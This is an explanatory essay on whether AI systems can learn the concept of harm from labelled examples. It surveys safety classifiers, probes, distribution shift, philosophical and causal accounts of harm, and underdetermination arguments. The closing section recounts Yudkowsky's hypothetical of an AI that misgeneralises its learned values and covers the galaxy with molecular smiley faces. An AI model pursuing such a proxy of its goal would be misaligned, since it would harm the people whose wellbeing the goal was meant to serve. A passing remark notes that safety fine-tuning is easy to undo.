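# Can the Concept of Harm Be Learned from Labelled Examples Alone?

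## The question and the terms it needs

Developers who want an AI system to avoid harm often start by training it on a large collection of cases that people or other AI systems have labelled harmful or harmless. They hope the system will then judge new cases correctly. Whether that hope is reasonable is a question for machine learning and for the philosophy and psychology of concepts. A system might be able to learn the concept of harm from cases and labels alone, or it might also need other concepts, a model of what causes what, or the reasons behind the labels.

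In the traditional procedure, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, people curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy and use them to train a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes. The classifier is not given the policy and must infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Some collections are much larger. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes one with about 328,000 samples, roughly 197,000 marked safe and 131,000 marked unsafe, for a model that screens prompts and conversations.

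An isolated labelled example is a case that comes with a verdict such as "harmful" but no explanation of the verdict and no indication of how the case relates to others. Many current datasets contain more than this. Each of the 811,897 samples in *DT-Guard* (2026) has a label of safe, unsafe or borderline, a label for the user's intent, a risk category, and written reasoning supplied by another language model. If a system does well after training on such material, that doesn't show how well it would have done with the verdicts alone.

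### Training cases, test cases and distribution shift

Learning from labelled cases is called supervised learning. The learner is now usually a neural network, which is made of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, or weights. The network produces an output for each case, and an algorithm compares that output with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce any error. Nobody writes down a rule for the network to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that the network discovers features in the data that programmers did not put there. The developer then tests the network on labelled cases that were not used in training, called test cases, and counts the mistakes.

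In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give the standard account of what a developer can expect from a good test score. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same pool, but this guarantee doesn't cover questions from outside the pool. They point out that when a program classifies X-rays well, nobody concludes that it understands vision.

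A classifier can pass a test of this kind without having learned the right concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the old example of an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, their wolves stand in snow too, and the classifier passes, even though a photograph of a wolf on a lawn would expose its mistake.

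Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of case a system trained on and the kinds it later meets. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model whose last stage of training consists almost entirely of short, friendly customer-support chats. If someone then deploys it to give medical or legal advice, it may still put agreeableness ahead of accuracy. Researchers can check for a shift without knowing its cause. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) does this by training a second classifier to guess whether a prompt came from the training set or the evaluation set. When both groups of prompts came from the same set, the classifier scored 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. A score well above that would mean that the two sets differ detectably, though the difference might have nothing to do with harm.

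For harm labels, a shift can be as ordinary as a move from one public dataset to another. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports on three versions of one safety filter, each trained on a different dataset. The versions were scored by F1, which is high only when a filter catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. Each scored between 84 and 89 out of 100 on test cases from its own dataset and between 69 and 83 on the other two. The training data also marked the words that made a prompt unsafe, so this was not a test of labels alone either. Part of the drop may come from inconsistent labelling rather than unfamiliar cases. Public safety datasets differ in their annotation criteria, as *DT-Guard* notes, so a filter can lose points because the second set of annotators used a different standard for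 what counts as unsafe.

### Three grades of learning a concept

Some philosophers hold that concepts are abilities. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats. Those are already two abilities, and distribution shift splits the ability to tell cats apart into two more. "Learning the concept of harm" can therefore name any of these:

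- *Sorting familiar cases*: giving the right verdict on new cases of the kinds that appeared in training.
- *Sorting unfamiliar cases*: giving the right verdict on kinds that training left out. At the limit, the learner's verdicts would match the concept's extension, the set of all cases, seen and unseen, to which the concept applies.
- *Using the concept*: explaining why something is harmful, inferring what would make it less so, and acting on the judgement.

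Researchers in different fields use the word "concept" differently. Those who study animals often ask only whether behaviour generalises across a category, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, while psychologists and philosophers tend to reserve the word for a mental representation that can figure in deliberate thought. On the stricter usage, a creature can sort things very well without having a concept of them. The encyclopedia gives the example of English speakers, who can hear a sharp difference between the sounds of "r" and "l" without having any concept of either sound that they could reason with.

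A system can also sort familiar cases and do little else. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) to find out what those numbers encode. On held-out requests from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On other collections, they missed most of the malicious requests, and one probe had an accuracy of 0.0% on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The team then had a language model rewrite malicious requests to make them harmless but keep their grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. The probes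 had learned to rely heavily on how malicious requests are phrased.

Probes do not always fail this way. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a group of probes for different kinds of harmfulness did well on HarmBench when applied to the middle layers of one Llama model. On a Qwen model, the same method labelled far more harmful requests as safe.

A model can also sort harmful prompts from harmless ones internally without using that distinction when it responds. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in languages with little training text, models often fail to respond safely to harmful prompts, even though their activations still separate these prompts from harmless ones. After calibration on a few examples from the new language, the best classifier for one model reached a balanced accuracy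 of 93% on one unfamiliar multilingual test set and 90% on another.

Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models can define a concept correctly and still often fail to apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to apply the concepts they had just defined, they got about 40% of the tasks wrong if they had to produce or edit an example, and a little over a quarter wrong if they only had to classify. None of the concepts was harm, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The finding matters here because people would readily accept a clear definition of harm as proof that someone has the concept, but it may be much weaker evidence that an AI system does.

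### Three senses of "framework"

The word "alone" needs defining as much as the word "learn" does. People who doubt that labels suffice usually say that the learner also needs a framework, by which they can mean a prior bias, a network of related concepts, or a set of stated principles.

A prior bias, or inductive bias, makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. Notation from Mancoridis and colleagues helps to show its effect. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that assigns 1 or 0 to every possible case, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. Let $F$ be the set of interpretations a certain kind of learner could arrive at. A small set of cases $S$ is enough for that learner if $f^*$ is the only interpretation in $F$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$.

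They devised this to explain why short exams work on people. They argue that human misunderstandings are few and patterned. Someone who thinks that a haiku runs 5-8-5, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. In learning, too, whether a few thousand harm labels are enough depends on what else is in $F$, which can differ between two learners with the same labels.

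Any finite set of labels fits several concepts that disagree about new cases (underdetermination), so a learner needs some prior bias to choose among them. If "framework" means prior bias, isolation can therefore exclude only a bias towards harm in particular, such as a built-in tendency to attend to pain or injury.

The idea of a network comes from philosophers who hold that a concept's identity depends on its relations to other concepts. Under the heading *inferential theories of concepts*, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, gives the example of water, which such theories tie to clear, drinkable and liquid. Local versions require only a few of these ties, and holistic versions require many or all of them. For harm, the related concepts would presumably include injury, interest and consent, as well as cause, because accounts of harm often compare what happened to someone with what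 would have happened otherwise. Isolation here means that the learner brings no concepts from elsewhere, though it may form them along the way. Someone who thinks labels are enough can therefore say that any system able to sort enough harms would have to develop something like the idea of injury.

Stated principles are the easiest to exclude because they are written down as a policy, a rule, or an explanation attached to a case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform it. The two methods also overlap, because OpenAI used labels to teach the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard how to apply principles, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling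 tasks.

The claim that labels are not enough is too vague to test until someone specifies what else a learner of harm needs. One could consistently hold that the learner needs a strong prior bias but no stated principles, or that it needs related concepts and that principles would only speed up learning.

### What changes when a model has been pretrained

Almost all the language models now trained on harm labels have already been pretrained. In pretraining, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and a language model learns to predict how a text continues. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. A developer could fine-tune a model on requests labelled harmful or harmless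 in the same way.

Labels can also reach a model indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model on these preferences until it can score answers that nobody has judged, then use its scores to train the model that writes the answers.

Distribution shift arises here too. As the answering model trains, its answers drift away from those that people compared, and the reward model's scores become less accurate. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lose more on unfamiliar answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tries to correct for this drift by adapting the reward model along the way. Rane and colleagues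 raise a different concern, arguing that RLHF operates on behaviour and that nobody knows whether the feedback leads a model to form human-like concepts.

It is unclear how deep fine-tuning goes. Developers can easily undo safety fine-tuning, which *You Are What You Eat* (2025) takes as a sign that this training creates only shallow structures. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that fine-tuning can change more than the behaviour the developer meant to change, even when the task has nothing to do with safety. Both can be true, since a change may have wide effects and still be easy to reverse.

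A pretrained model therefore never receives a label in isolation, in any of the three senses. Pretraining has already biased it strongly towards some generalisations over others. Its training text uses "harm" alongside "injury", "consent" and "damages", and includes laws, codes of conduct and arguments about what counts as harm and why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that the abilities of language models probably depend on representing words by the other words they appear with, but adds that this does not imply that the models understand what they represent. Still, learning from a few thousand labels may be much easier for such a model, because it may only have to identify a distinction it already represents.

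If a system starts from random weights and has no other data, the question is whether labels can build the concept. For a pretrained system, the question is whether labels can select the right concept from the many that the model can already express, and whether the model then uses it. Results for one kind of system transfer poorly to the other. Wang and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which have no pretraining and only count words and short runs of words. These classifiers sorted familiar requests with accuracies between 84% and 100%, which shows what labels can do with almost no framework, but only for the lowest grade of learning. The probes are harder to classify because they start untrained but take their inputs from a pretrained model. When a probe mistakes a question about bread for a question about bombs, the underlying model may still represent the difference in a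 form that the probe's training labels didn't pick out.

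## What harm is and which facts decide whether it occurred

Someone who labels a case as harm can be mistaken, but Zhou's 2026 survey of the debate found significant disagreement among philosophers about what counts as harm. The rival accounts agree about plain cases such as an unprovoked stabbing. They differ over which facts decide whether harm occurred, and therefore over what a system would need to know to tell harms from other events.

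### Four accounts of harm

The *counterfactual comparative account* measures harm against what would have happened to the person otherwise. Hanna (2015) states in *Harm* that an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of the event. The closest such world is the one that most resembles the actual world.

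On a *temporal account*, a person is harmed when she becomes worse off than she was before. On a *non-comparative account*, she is harmed if she is badly off, without comparison to any baseline. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman lists the relevant states as pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. Unruh argues in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that either condition, being worse off or being badly off, is enough for harm.

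The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a definition of harm that would help decide what the state may forbid. In *Harm to Others*, he defined harm in this sense as a *wrongful setback to interests*, one that also violates the person's rights. Harm is then a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and nobody can apply it without a view about rights. The harm principle holds that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, sorts readings of this principle partly by whether they make "harm" depend on other moral commitments, as Feinberg's definition does.

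Accounts of harm also differ on how an act must be connected with the person's condition. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* contrasts this with causal accounts, on which an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state. That state may be bad in itself, worse than her state before the event, or worse than the state she would otherwise have been in. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a causal account with a historical baseline.

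### Four hard cases

Two teams of computer scientists have used cases from this literature to test formal definitions of harm. The theft below comes from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), and the gift comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022).

- *Pre-emption*: Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later.
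- *Failing to benefit*: Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them.
- *A person who would not otherwise exist*: a couple conceive a child who will have a painful inherited disease but a life worth living. If they had waited, they would have had a different child.
- *Painful treatment that saves a life*: with the patient's consent, a surgeon amputates the leg of someone who feels well but has a tumour that would have killed her.

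| Account | Alice steals first | Batman keeps the clubs | Child with the disease | Amputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Temporal | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Non-comparative | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Wrongful setback | Harm, if a setback means being worse off than before | No harm | No clear verdict | No harm |

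The usual intuitions are that Alice harmed Bob, that Batman did not harm Robin, and that the surgeon did the patient no harm overall. The counterfactual comparative account gets the first two cases wrong. It implies that Alice's theft did not harm Bob, because he would have lost his clubs anyway, and that Batman harmed Robin by not giving him the gift, because Robin would have been better off with it.

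The temporal account gets both right, but it fails if Bob is owed the clubs rather than offered them as a gift. Suppose that he has already paid for them and the shop's clerk refuses to hand them over. The clerk has harmed Bob, even though Bob is no worse off than he was a minute earlier.

A non-comparative account has trouble with victims who remain comfortable. A man without golf clubs is not in a bad state, and Richens and colleagues point out that neither is a lottery winner who has had half the prize stolen. The account does better when the pre-empted event is a death. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. Death is on Harman's list, so the account counts the heart attack as a harm even though Batman was about to die anyway.

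The child with the disease is the best case for the non-comparative account, because the child has no earlier state to compare with and a life worth living is not worse than never existing. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that one can harm or benefit someone by bringing her into existence, but a comparison with non-existence would still favour creating this child. Gardner (2014) rejects the non-comparative account but thinks other accounts of harm may still explain what is wrong in such cases.

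Defenders of a non-comparative account can accept that the surgeon does harm and add that she is justified. In a related example from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica saves Betty from drowning in a river but breaks her arm while pulling her out. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking the arm. Beckers and colleagues reply that this depends on whether a gentler rescue was possible, and that reasonable people might disagree about that.

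Feinberg's definition fits common intuitions best, but applying it requires knowing who is entitled to what. It also leaves out heart attacks and earthquakes, which set back people's interests without wronging anyone.

### Whether to give up the notion

De Villiers-Botha (2018) explains in *Harm* that Bradley considered the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible one available, but thought that pre-emption and failing to benefit were fatal to it. Bradley concluded from such problems that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. If he is right, there may be no single concept for a system to learn from the label "harm", so a developer might do better to label pain, financial loss and violations of rights separately.

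Hanna defends the counterfactual comparative account against both problems. De Villiers-Botha argues that his defence fails and that the two problems have the same cause. People rely on unstated ideas about well-being when they judge a case, but the account cannot use these ideas because it is supposed to be neutral between theories of well-being.

Alastair Norcross holds that the baseline varies with context. *Some Acts Really Harm* replies that moral theorists can keep the standard account and call some acts harmful outright. Counterfactual accounts are still dominant, according to Adam Wingårdh's abstract for *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026). He thinks objections from special cases have limited force, but he has a further objection of his own.

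The two teams of computer scientists keep the notion of harm and try to make its hidden parts explicit. Both observe that pre-emption was already a problem for theories of causation, and that the tools developed there also apply to harm.

### A definition with a causal model and a default

Beckers and colleagues start with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, one changes a variable by hand and solves the equations again. They add a variable $O$ for the outcome, a utility function $u$ that scores each outcome from 0 to 1, and a default utility $d$. The default is roughly what the person was entitled to expect. An action that led to outcome $o$ harmed the person if:

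- **H1**: $u(o) < d$, so the outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2**: there is an alternative action and a better outcome $o'$ such that doing the actual thing rather than the alternative caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition:

- **H3**: $u(o) \leq u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what the alternative would really have led to.

"Caused" has a technical meaning in H2. When we switch to the alternative action, we may hold some other variables at their actual values. This resolves the case of Batman's heart attack. The cannonball did not in fact kill him, so we hold that fixed, remove the heart attack, and find that he lives.

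In the main example, an autonomous car approaches a stationary car on a highway. It will hit the other car within 8 seconds, but its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, so the autonomous car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

Let $C=1$ mean that the stationary car is there, $F=1$ that the autonomous car steers towards the fence, $FH=1$ that it hits the fence, and $CH=1$ that it hits the stationary car. The equations are:

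$$F=C,\qquad FH=F,\qquad CH=C\wedge\neg FH$$

The outcome is worth 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default is that Bob is unhurt, so $d=1$.

Bob's actual utility is 0.5, which is below the default and satisfies H1. For H2, change $F$ to 0 and hold $CH$ at its actual value of 0. The car hits nothing and Bob's utility is 1, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. For H3, change $F$ to 0 again but let the equations determine $CH$. The car hits the stationary car and Bob's utility is 0, which is worse than what happened. The harm was therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

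Bob disagrees, saying he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. This adds a third option, $F=2$, with a utility of 1. If he is right, H3 is satisfied and the car strictly harmed him. The crash is the same in both models, so a video of it would not settle the dispute.

Whether harm occurred depends on the default as much as on the list of options. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The two cases can have the same causal structure and utilities and differ only in the default.

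The team's sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), defines the amount of harm as the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility. If a normal tip is worth 0.2 to the waiter, but the best he could have got was 0.05 and he receives 0.01, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual comparative account into a quantity that a machine could calculate. Suppose that an agent takes action $a$ in context $x$ and the outcome is $y$. Let $U$ be the utility that the person affected actually receives, and $U^*$ the utility she would have received if the agent had taken a default action, which serves as the baseline. The harm is:

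$$h=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;U^*-U)\;\big|\;a,x,y\big]$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the probability-weighted average over the outcomes the default action might have had. These probabilities come from a causal model and take into account what actually happened. The maximum sets negative differences to zero, so the chance that the person would have been worse off under the default does not cancel the chance that she would have been better off. The expected harm of an action is the average of $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

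"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but only Treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without treatment.

In the causal model, patients can have three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. A patient who takes Treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of $0.4\times0.5=0.2$. She would have died anyway, so the harm compared with no treatment is 0. A patient who takes Treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Half of the allergic patients are robust and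 would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$.

The team also proves that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's. Both treatments raise the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8, a difference of 0.3. Treatment 1 does this with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and Treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. A system that maximises expected utility therefore ranks them equally.

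The figure of 0.1 assumes that allergy and robustness are independent. Treatment 2 would do no harm if every allergic patient would have died untreated, and its harm would be 0.2 if every allergic patient were robust. The recovery rates are the same in all three cases, so counting only survivors in a trial of any size would not show which case is true.

The distinction could affect prescriptions. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of responses to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to trial data. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. The 90% figure also relies on assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to different doses.

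The two teams have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never be harmful. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, the guideline treatment is the obvious default, so the definition assigns it zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants to compare it with no treatment, and on that comparison the drug did harm the patient.

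In their own counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a different sharpshooter would have shot the soldier instead. The definition from Beckers and colleagues allows us to hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire, and it then implies that the officer harmed a man he could not have saved. H3 does not help, because the soldier would have died anyway.

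### What the theorem about distribution shift proves

One might hope to avoid causal models by penalising deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind works in every environment. Their theorem is about *factual objectives*, which assign a fixed score $J(a,x,y)$ to each combination of action, context and outcome. A system with such an objective chooses the action with the highest expected score. A reward model that scores outcomes in this way is one example. The theorem makes three assumptions:

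- The context includes every common cause of the action and the outcome.
- In some context, the user's utility depends on outcomes for the default action and at least two others. For any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for the user than the worst outcome of the other.
- The distribution shift may change how actions lead to outcomes, but nothing else.

Therefore, for every factual objective there is some shift after which maximising it is *strictly harmful*, meaning that the system may choose an action when another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. If the objective is the user's own utility, this can happen with only two available actions, the default and one other. Retraining in the new environment does not help if the scoring function stays the same.

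The proof uses two environments, and each action has the same outcome probabilities in both. The environments differ only in how often the people who do badly under one action would have done well under the default. That action is therefore more harmful than a second action in one environment and less harmful in the other, although the two actions have equal expected utility in both. A factual objective gives each action the same expected score in both environments, so it must permit the more harmful choice in at least one.

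The theorem does not show that such a shift is likely. According to the paper's abstract, standard algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after distribution shifts, but the proof covers only certain shifts. The proof also treats feedback as a fixed function of action, context and outcome, so it would not cover clinicians who learned that the patient population had changed and revised their verdicts.

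Richens and colleagues propose an objective that subtracts a multiple of expected harm from expected utility. They prove that maximising this objective is not strictly harmful in any environment, but calculating it requires the causal model.

### Whether labels can supply the missing facts

Suppose a hospital's records show only each patient's treatment and whether she lived, and someone who knows all the facts labels each death as harm or not harm. Half of the deaths after Treatment 2 would be labelled harm, and none of the deaths after Treatment 1. A classifier could learn this difference from the labels, but it could only guess whether any one death after Treatment 2 was harm. If the allergy later affected only patients who would have died anyway, the classifier's guesses would be wrong half of the time, and the change would not show in the death rates.

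Labels might still teach harm if the records contained more. If they also showed whether each patient was robust, resistant and allergic, there would be only 24 possible kinds of case, because each of the eight combinations of traits has three options, including no treatment. With no treatment as the baseline, the correct label is "harm" whenever a robust patient dies. An ordinary classifier could learn this rule from cases and verdicts, without a causal model of its own. The examples would still be isolated, since none would include an explanation of its verdict or a link to another case. Whoever decided that robustness was worth recording would have put the causal knowledge into the descriptions.

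That knowledge is hard to get in practice, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Counterfactual harm* notes that a simulation makes such comparisons possible, because the programmer knows the hidden traits and can run each case again with a different action. In other settings, researchers have to add assumptions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps experts make predictions, and counts harm only where an expert would have been right without the software. Under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate or bound the average harm from observational data, but that average doesn't provide a label for a particular case.

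A learner that already knows something about causes could manage with less detailed descriptions. Richens and colleagues point out that people reason about what would have happened without having perfect causal models, and that deep-learning systems have begun to make useful counterfactual inferences in areas such as medical imaging. Such a learner would use a framework, meaning a network of related concepts, to fill in what the description omits. Labelled prompts also omit facts needed to judge harm. An answer that repeats information found in any library may leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it, but the wording of the prompt does not show whether this is so.

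Causes and alternatives are sometimes still not enough to decide whether harm occurred. Richens and colleagues discuss two such cases. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve from stealing \$2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who has no way to save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have equivalent causal models, yet the usual intuition is that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft. Richens and colleagues conclude that people are asking a different question in each case. They ask what Alice's act did to Bob apart from its effect on Eve in the theft, and what it did to him overall in the shooting.

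Neither team has a general rule for choosing the default, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice between the two questions to whoever applies the definition. This gap partly supports using labels, since philosophers test proposed rules against verdicts on described cases, and a labelled dataset can contain such cases and verdicts. But the descriptions would have to mention that Alice fired to spare Bob from torture. If the descriptions gave only the causal structure and the utilities, the learner would receive the same input twice with opposite labels.

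## Why finitely many labels fit many different concepts

Suppose that a developer could put every fact that bears on harm into the description of each case. A learner could still draw the wrong lesson from the labels. Imagine that someone labels six events. A stabbing, a poisoning and the breaking of a leg get the label "harm". A meal, a lift home and an operation that the patient agreed to get the label "not harm". Assume that the poison caused pain and that the operation relieved an illness. At least three rules fit all six labels:

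- *The welfare rule*: an event is harm if it leaves the person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
- *The injury rule*: an event is harm if it injures her body without her consent.
- *The pain rule*: an event is harm if it causes her pain that she did not accept.

Three further events have no labels. A thief takes \$50 from a man who never notices. A paramedic restarts an unconscious patient's heart and breaks two of her ribs, which hurt when she wakes up. A nurse murders a sleeping man with a painless injection.

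| Rule | Unnoticed theft | Resuscitation | Painless injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Harm | Not harm | Harm |
| Injury | Not harm | Harm | Harm |
| Pain | Not harm | Harm | Not harm |

No two rules classify all three events the same way. Most people would probably agree with the welfare rule each time, but the six labels give no reason to prefer it.

Labelling the three new events that way would eliminate the injury rule and the pain rule, but other rivals to the welfare rule would remain. One is "leaves the person worse off than she was before", which fits all nine labels. This rule and the welfare rule give different answers when Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Labelling Alice's theft would eliminate one of the two, but the remaining rule would still have rivals.

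More than one concept of harm will fit the labels until every possible case has been labelled. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each event, which gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions. A concept of harm, considered only as a way of sorting these descriptions, could count any subset of them as harm. Now take a description that has no label. For every function that fits the labels and classifies this description as harm, there is another that classifies it as not harm and agrees with the first everywhere else. So exactly half of the functions that fit the labels classify it as harm. A learner with no preference among these functions would know no more about the unlabelled case after training than before.

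### Grue and quaddition

Most of the surviving functions look absurd, but the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what is wrong with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his example about emeralds. Let $t$ be some future time. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after $t$ will be blue.

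Goodman pointed out that we cannot reject "grue" merely because it mentions a time, since which words mention a time depends on the language one starts from. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before $t$, and otherwise green. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen, so for her "green" would be the word that mentions a time.

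Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People prefer "green" because they have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this doesn't solve the riddle either. But even if Goodman was right, the preference comes from a history of using certain words, which a learner that had only the emeralds would lack.

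One such rival to the concept of harm is "whatever these annotators would label harm", which is much less contrived than grue. It fits every label the annotators have given, and no further label from them could count against it. If some of their labels are mistaken, it fits the labels better than the correct concept does.

Saul Kripke found a related problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it roughly as follows. A woman who has never dealt with numbers above 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both addition and quaddition. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory of everything she has done or thought, and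 asks what fact about her made it true that she meant addition.

She could answer that she learned a general rule for adding, but she would have to state the rule in words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too. She could instead point to her disposition to give the sum, but some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Kripke also considered an appeal to the simplicity of addition and didn't think it answered the sceptic.

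According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented the argument as it struck him and did not endorse it. Some philosophers accept that there is no fact about what a speaker means and try to explain talk of meaning without one. Others defend a more refined account of dispositions, or hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that needs no further explanation.

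If the sceptic's argument works against labels, it also works against stated principles. A developer could supplement the six cases with the principle that harm is a wrongful setback to interests. The learner would then need to know what counts as wrongful and which interests matter, and any explanation would consist of more words or more cases. People do agree about how to continue from examples and rules, so something besides the examples and rules must explain their agreement.

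### Hibbard's smiles

A dispute about AI values concerned the same gap between examples and concepts. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour.

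In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls objecting that such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and would not be fooled by microscopic pictures.

Yudkowsky answers that noticing a difference is easy, but classifying is a different kind of problem. A machine can tell a molecular smiley from a human smile by comparing pixels, but that does not settle whether both belong in the category the machine learned from its training pictures. In his example, those pictures show smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A category that includes only human smiles fits the training labels, and so does one that also includes molecular smileys, because no training picture showed a molecular smiley.

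He also counts the possibilities. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels. There are therefore $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images, and

$$2^{2^{65{,}536}}$$

possible ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Without an inductive bias, the learner would need at least $2^{65{,}536}$ labelled examples, one for each possible image.

The count is right, but it doesn't show that a trained machine would choose the category that includes molecular smileys. Yudkowsky himself says the choice depends on how the AI performs induction. Hibbard could argue that a machine that reads faces better than people do probably has an inductive bias close to theirs. But skill at reading ordinary faces is evidence only about how the machine classifies ordinary faces.

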